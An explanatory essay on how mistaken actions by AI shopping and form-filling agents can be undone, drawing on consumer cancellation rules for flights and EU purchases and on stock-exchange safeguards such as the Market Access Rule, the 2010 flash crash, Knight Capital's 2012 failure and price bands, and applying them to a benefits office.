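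It would make sense to remove the approval step first for items the user can return for free. An agent that orders the wrong batteries causes a little inconvenience, but booking the wrong flight can cost the user hundreds of dollars. Wagman's example of a useful instruction, "nothing nonrefundable without asking me", would be a good default.

### The 24-hour rule for flights

The Boston user may still have a legal right to cancel the non-refundable ticket. Under a US Department of Transportation rule, an airline must choose either to hold a reservation at the quoted price for 24 hours without payment or to let the customer cancel without penalty within 24 hours of booking.

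If the user doesn't notice an agent's mistake, a reservation on hold lapses and the user pays nothing, whereas a booking with a right to cancel stands and the user loses the fare. A hold therefore protects better against an agent's error, provided that the agent can't confirm the booking itself. But with a hold, someone who wanted the ticket can lose it by forgetting to pay.

The rule applies only to bookings made at least seven days before departure, so that the airline has time to resell the seat. It also covers only bookings made directly with the airline. If the agent had used a travel website, the user would have depended on that website's policy. An operator could reduce this risk by having its agents book directly with airlines unless the user asks otherwise.

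### The EU's 14-day right of withdrawal

The EU gives consumers much longer for most online purchases. They can withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason, and for goods the period starts on delivery. The seller must refund the price and the standard delivery charge within 14 days of hearing that the customer is withdrawing, but may delay the refund until the goods arrive or the customer proves they were sent. The customer usually pays to return the goods, and may have to cover any loss in value from using them more than necessary to inspect them. If the seller fails to tell the customer about this right, the customer gets up to 12 more months to withdraw.

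The right to cancel does not depend on who made the mistake. A user whose agent bought the wrong coat doesn't have to prove what they asked for or argue with the operator about a mandate, so cancelling is a better remedy than a chargeback for most small purchases.

However, the law leaves out many purchases that are hard to resell. Customers can't withdraw from an order for custom-made or perishable goods, or from a booking for a hotel, hire car or event on a particular date. They lose the right to withdraw from a download once it starts, if they agreed to this beforehand. The right doesn't cover passenger transport, so the same mistaken flight booking within Europe might have no free cancellation period. The US rule shows that a short window can work even for flights, as long as it closes well before departure.

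Since 19 June 2026, businesses that sell to EU consumers online have also had to let them withdraw electronically. The website or app must display a function labelled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear, throughout the withdrawal period. The customer enters their name, the order and a contact address, then confirms with a second button. The seller must promptly send an acknowledgement that states the date and time of the withdrawal.

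An online cancellation form helps people who would otherwise have to find an email address or write a letter, and it gives an agent a standard way to correct a mistake. The form also makes it easier for an agent to cancel the wrong order. A shop can reduce this risk by sending the acknowledgement to the address on the original order as well as the one entered in the form. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce* treats making a purchase and starting a return as separate permissions, and rates both as high risk.

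Refund processes designed for people may not work well for agents. *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* (Jarboe, 2026) reports that Shopify orders from AI shopping had grown 15-fold. It also reports that tests by the software-testing company QAwerk found shops' refund processes unready for agents that work at machine speed.

### How often customers send things back

The National Retail Federation, a US trade group, estimated in 2025 that customers would return 19.3% of that year's online sales. The figure is based on retailers' own estimates and includes clothes that didn't fit, so it is a poor measure of how often people correct ordering mistakes. But it shows that shops can stay in business while taking back a large share of what they sell online.

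Agents could raise the return rate by making returns effortless. An agent told to find a coat that fits might order four sizes and send back three, leaving the shop to inspect and repack them. Where the law allows it, a shop could charge for returns once a customer has sent back many items, and exempt orders the customer cancels before dispatch. This would encourage people to correct mistakes early, when doing so costs the shop least.

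### How long an undo window needs to be

An undo window works only if someone discovers the mistake before it closes. Suppose the time to discovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of m days, which means that an undiscovered error is equally likely to come to light on any day. A window of w days then catches this share of errors:

1 − exp(−w/m)

Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false police tip. If that were the average delay, a one-day cancellation window would catch about 1% of errors and a 14-day window about 18%. Catching 95% would require a window of about 216 days.

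| Average time to discovery | Caught within 1 day | Caught within 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 1 day | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 7 days | 13% | 86% |
| 72 days | 1% | 18% |

One incident can't establish the average delay. Even if the exponential formula were exactly right, a single delay of 72 days would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with an average anywhere from about 20 days to nearly eight years. The police tip was also unusual because there was no user to notice it.

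Errors in purchases are also more likely to surface on some days than on others. Someone who receives the wrong coat will probably notice when they open the parcel, which is when the EU's 14 days begin. Someone with a ticket for the wrong weekend might notice only when they try to check in, long after the 24 hours have passed. When the EU's window starts therefore matters as much as how long it lasts.

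In the table, cutting the average delay from seven days to one raises the figure for a one-day window from 13% to 63%, without making the airline hold a seat any longer. The simplest way to shorten the delay is to notify the user immediately. The airline could message the user, preferably at a phone number they have already confirmed, with the dates, the price, the words "non-refundable after 24 hours" and a link to cancel.

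## Stock exchanges: rules for orders sent by machines

Traders send a stock exchange orders, which are instructions to buy or sell a number of shares, often at a stated price. A trade becomes binding when the exchange matches two orders, which can take less than a thousandth of a second. The exchange can't give every buyer a day to cancel, because the seller may already have spent the money on other shares.

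Exchanges also have long experience with submissions from machines. High-frequency trading firms use fast computers to send large numbers of orders, and a single firm can make more than a million trades a day. By 2010, these firms accounted for half or more of US trading, by many estimates, according to *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* (Schapiro, 2010). Mary Schapiro chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, at the time.

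### Naming the algorithm and the person

The EU's main law on financial markets, MiFID II, sets rules for exchanges in Article 48, *Systems resilience, circuit breakers and electronic trading*. An exchange must be able to identify which orders algorithms generated, which algorithm generated each one, and who initiated it. Its members, the firms that may trade on it directly, supply this information by flagging their orders. Regulators can ask to see it.

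ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, describes algorithmic trading as trading in which an algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order. The test is therefore whether software decided any part of the order, regardless of who or what submitted it. A benefits office could similarly ask on its form whether an agent decided any of the answers. This would tell staff what to check, because an agent that works out a claimant's income can make different mistakes from one that types a figure the claimant dictated.

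Naming the algorithm also gives more information than Web Bot Auth, which identifies only the operator. If one version of an agent misreads a date field, an office that has recorded version numbers can find the affected applications and leave the rest alone.

Some members let customers send orders electronically under the member's name. Article 48 requires the exchange to be able to stop one such customer's orders without stopping the member's other orders. A public office similarly needs to be able to stop one abusive user without shutting out everyone else who uses the same operator's agents. The operator would have to attach a code for each user, such as a pseudonym like those used with personhood credentials.

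### Checks before an order reaches the market

Article 48 also requires exchanges to reject orders that are clearly erroneous or exceed set limits on price or volume. Exchanges must be able to slow the flow of orders when their systems approach capacity, much as a token bucket would.

The exchange also limits each firm's ratio of unexecuted orders to trades. By a simple count, a firm that sends 1,000 orders and completes 10 trades has a ratio of 99 to 1. The limit restricts firms that burden the exchange with orders they mostly withdraw. The exchange may also charge more for a cancelled order than for one that leads to a trade.

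A public office should be careful about copying these measures. Refusing people who have had many applications rejected would penalise those with unusual cases, and a resident who withdraws a form after two minutes is probably correcting a mistake. But the office could track the share of incomplete forms from each operator's agents and contact the operator if that share suddenly rises.

In the US, much of the checking falls to brokers, the firms that give investors access to an exchange. Some brokers used to let customers send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier, with no checks at all. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) ended this practice, which traders called "naked" access. To show the danger, the SEC considered a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, for two minutes before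 anyone notices:

1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million

Under the Market Access Rule, a broker must have controls designed to reject orders that would exceed a credit or capital limit, that have an unreasonable price or size, or that appear to be duplicates. With limited exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself and can't rely on the customer's assurances. It must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

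FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, lists gaps in brokers' checks, including limits too loose for the firm's business and temporary limit increases with no procedure for reversing them, but doesn't say how many firms had them. These gaps occurred at regulated companies with a legal duty to check, so a public office should not rely on checks by AI agents' operators alone.

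FINRA distinguishes "hard" blocks, which stop an order, from "soft" blocks, which hold it until a member of staff decides whether to release it. It recommends that staff record their reasons for releasing an order and that a supervisor review them. Soft blocks suit a benefits office better, because an unusual claim may be genuine.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell 573 points in five minutes, then regained 543 in about a minute and a half. Some shares fell much further. One opened above $40, traded for a penny, and closed above $40.

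Schapiro attributed such prices to a combination of automatic orders. Many investors had told their brokers to sell if a share fell to a certain level, at whatever price was available. Some professional buyers had withdrawn, leaving only "stub quotes", which are offers to buy at prices, such as one cent, at which nobody expected to trade. The exchanges' computers matched the investors' sell orders with these quotes.

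After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 pm at prices at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. They cancelled 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that many more trades at badly depressed prices were not cancelled.

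If a share cost $40 at 2:40, someone who sold it for $16, exactly 60% less, got the share back, but someone who sold it for $17 lost $23 and had no remedy under the rule.

Cancellation could also hurt the buyer. A trader who bought at $16 and resold at $30 expected to make $14 a share. The exchanges cancelled the purchase but not the sale, so the trader still owed the shares. Buying replacements at $40 meant losing $10 a share.

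The exchanges chose the 60% threshold for cancelling trades after the crash, so traders couldn't know during it which trades would stand. FOW reports that when firms' automatic systems shut down, their traders considered, among other things, whether the exchanges might cancel trades. This uncertainty may therefore have kept some buyers away when sellers most needed them.

In June 2010 the SEC approved automatic pauses for shares in the S&P 500 index that moved 10% or more in five minutes. In September it approved fixed cancellation thresholds in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010). The main ones were:

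| Event | Distance from the reference price at which exchanges cancel |
|---|---|
| A pause in one share, priced at $25 or less | 10% |
| A pause in one share, priced from $25 to $50 | 5% |
| A pause in one share, priced above $50 | 3% |
| 5 to 19 shares, no pause | 10% |
| 20 or more shares, no pause | 30% |

The rules also stopped exchanges from departing from their thresholds when a trader's computer system failed. They could still do so when an exchange's own system failed.

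Fixed thresholds are more predictable, but they can make manipulation possible. One commenter warned that a trader might cause an error in one more stock to move an event from the 10% threshold to the 30% one. The SEC replied that it would pursue manipulation and watch how the rules worked.

Four commenters wanted exchanges to correct the price of mistaken trades instead of cancelling them. The trader in the example would then have paid more for the shares but could still have delivered them. The SEC approved the cancellation rules without this change, calling them a "productive first step". Correction is often the better remedy for a public office too, as with the building plans for the wrong house.

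### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how Knight prepared for a new trading programme that started on 1 August 2012. A technician copying new code to eight servers missed one, which still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Orders for the new programme switched that function on.

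The old function split a customer's order into smaller ones and originally stopped once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted those shares and did not retest the rest of the function. The function therefore kept sending orders after it had filled the customer's order.

In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some companies and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in others. It lost more than $460 million.

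Knight had several chances to prevent this or limit the damage. Its systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which made things worse by activating the old function there too.

The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the software sending orders. If the positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second.

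The Market Access Rule had been in force for more than a year when Knight's software failed. Knight checked orders entering the faulty software but had no adequate checks on orders leaving it. Comparing the orders going in with those coming out would have revealed the problem almost immediately. A limit on unexecuted orders probably would not have revealed it, because so many of Knight's orders led to trades.

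Identifying the sender didn't help much either. Brokers trade under their own identifiers, so the exchanges could tell that the orders came from Knight, but they had no automatic way to know that Knight didn't want the shares.

### Why most of Knight's trades stood

The New York Stock Exchange examined trading in 140 stocks and cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Because so many stocks were involved, the threshold for cancellation under the 2010 rules was a price 30% away from normal. Most of Knight's trades were apparently within that limit. Knight's mistake was in the number of shares, which the price-based rule did not take into account.

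This limit on cancelling trades is defensible. In its 2010 order, the SEC reasoned that exchanges should cancel a trade only if its price should have put the parties "on notice" of a possible error. People who sold shares to Knight at normal prices had no such warning, and cancelling their trades would have moved part of Knight's loss to them even though they had done nothing wrong.

Financial Planning's *Schapiro* reports that Schapiro saw no good reason to "socialize the losses from their technology mistakes". Knight could have prevented the error, and its shareholders had accepted the risks of its business. But the rule did not protect some investors who had accepted no such risk. Knight's trading contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 stocks, and the SEC found that some other traders got worse prices as a result. They generally had no right to cancel their trades if the price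 had moved by less than 30%.

The reasoning applies to operators better than to users. An operator can test its agent and spread the cost of errors over many customers, while a claimant may have no savings to cover a lost payment. Correcting a benefit claim also rarely takes anything from another person, so the office has less reason to refuse a correction.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case under the Market Access Rule, without admitting or denying the findings, according to the SEC (2013). *How the Knight Algo-Glitch Might Impact You* (2012) reports that the SEC kept the cancellation rule but sped up work on requirements for exchanges' own computer systems. At an SEC meeting, the industry proposed "kill switches" that would let exchanges cut off a malfunctioning firm.

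A related EU rule, *Means to ensure resilience*, requires a trading firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. Cancelling orders would not have reversed the trades Knight had already made. To stop the losses from growing, Knight also had to stop its software from sending new orders, and it had no clear procedure for deciding when to disconnect.

### From cancelling trades to preventing them

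Since 2013, US exchanges have used price bands to prevent many trades they would otherwise have to cancel. If a share's reference price is $20, the bands might be $18 and $22. The exchange won't execute a trade outside the bands, and if the price stays at either one, trading pauses for five minutes.

In a 2022 Federal Register notice, the exchange NYSE Arca argued that this could protect better than cancellation because it prevents the mistaken trade. It proposed that trades within the bands should stand, with a few exceptions. TXSE's *Clearly Erroneous Execution Rules* (2026) describes the same approach and says the Texas exchange's rule matches those of other US stock exchanges.

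An automatic price check can go wrong when it starts from the wrong price. If a company merges every ten of its shares into one, a $5 share should now cost $50. If trading opens at $5 by mistake, the software sets the bands at $4.50 and $5.50, and trades at about a tenth of the right price pass the check. Under an exception, the exchange can still cancel these trades by using $50 as the reference.

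A benefits office would face a similar problem if it checked claims against last year's tax records. The check would flag an accurate claim from someone who lost their job in March, but miss the error if an agent had copied last year's salary. When a claim doesn't match the records, the office should ask the claimant about it rather than refusing the claim.

NYSE Arca still allowed cancellation in early and late trading, when the bands did not apply. In August 2026 the SEC approved temporary bands for overnight trading (*Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment*, 2026). The proposal set the bands 20% above and below two reference prices, with minimum widths for low-priced shares, and included no automatic pauses, according to FindKnowDo's *Exchanges Propose Price-Band Protections for Overnight Stock Trading*.

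### What a benefits office can borrow

Exchanges have advantages that few public websites share.

| What an exchange has | How it helps | A benefits office's position |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed members | The exchange can set conditions and exclude firms that break them | It must serve everyone entitled, whichever agent they use |
| Standard messages | Software can check every order | It can check dates and amounts, but not a written account of an illness |
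| Market prices | Many errors are visible without asking the sender | It has no price, and its records may be out of date |
| A supervisor | Exchanges and brokers follow common rules and can face penalties | Usually nobody inspects operators' checks on the forms their agents send |

The office can impose some of these conditions on operators that want to use its API. In return for a key, an operator could agree to identify the agent's version, check for duplicates, and compare the number of forms its agents send with the number its users requested. That comparison would catch a fault like Knight's. Agents could still use the ordinary web page, so the office would need its own limits there.

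A kill switch like the ones exchanges use would also work here. The office should be able to suspend one API key in seconds, and should decide in advance who may do so and on what evidence, so that staff don't have to work that out while thousands of forms arrive.

A trading pause needs more adaptation. An exchange can stop trading in a share for five minutes with little harm to most investors, but closing a benefits form for an afternoon could make someone miss a deadline. During a surge, the office should keep accepting applications, as it would when a token bucket is empty, but delay automatic decisions until staff have found the cause. An urgent claim, such as one from a family about to lose its home, should go to a caseworker during the delay.

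The office can also allow much more time for corrections than an exchange can. Under the 2010 rules, exchanges generally had to act within 30 minutes of detecting a mistaken trade, because other people were already relying on it. Few people besides the claimant rely on a benefit application, so the office could publish a correction period of several months. It could also state which mistakes it will correct without requiring proof of whether the claimant or the agent made them.
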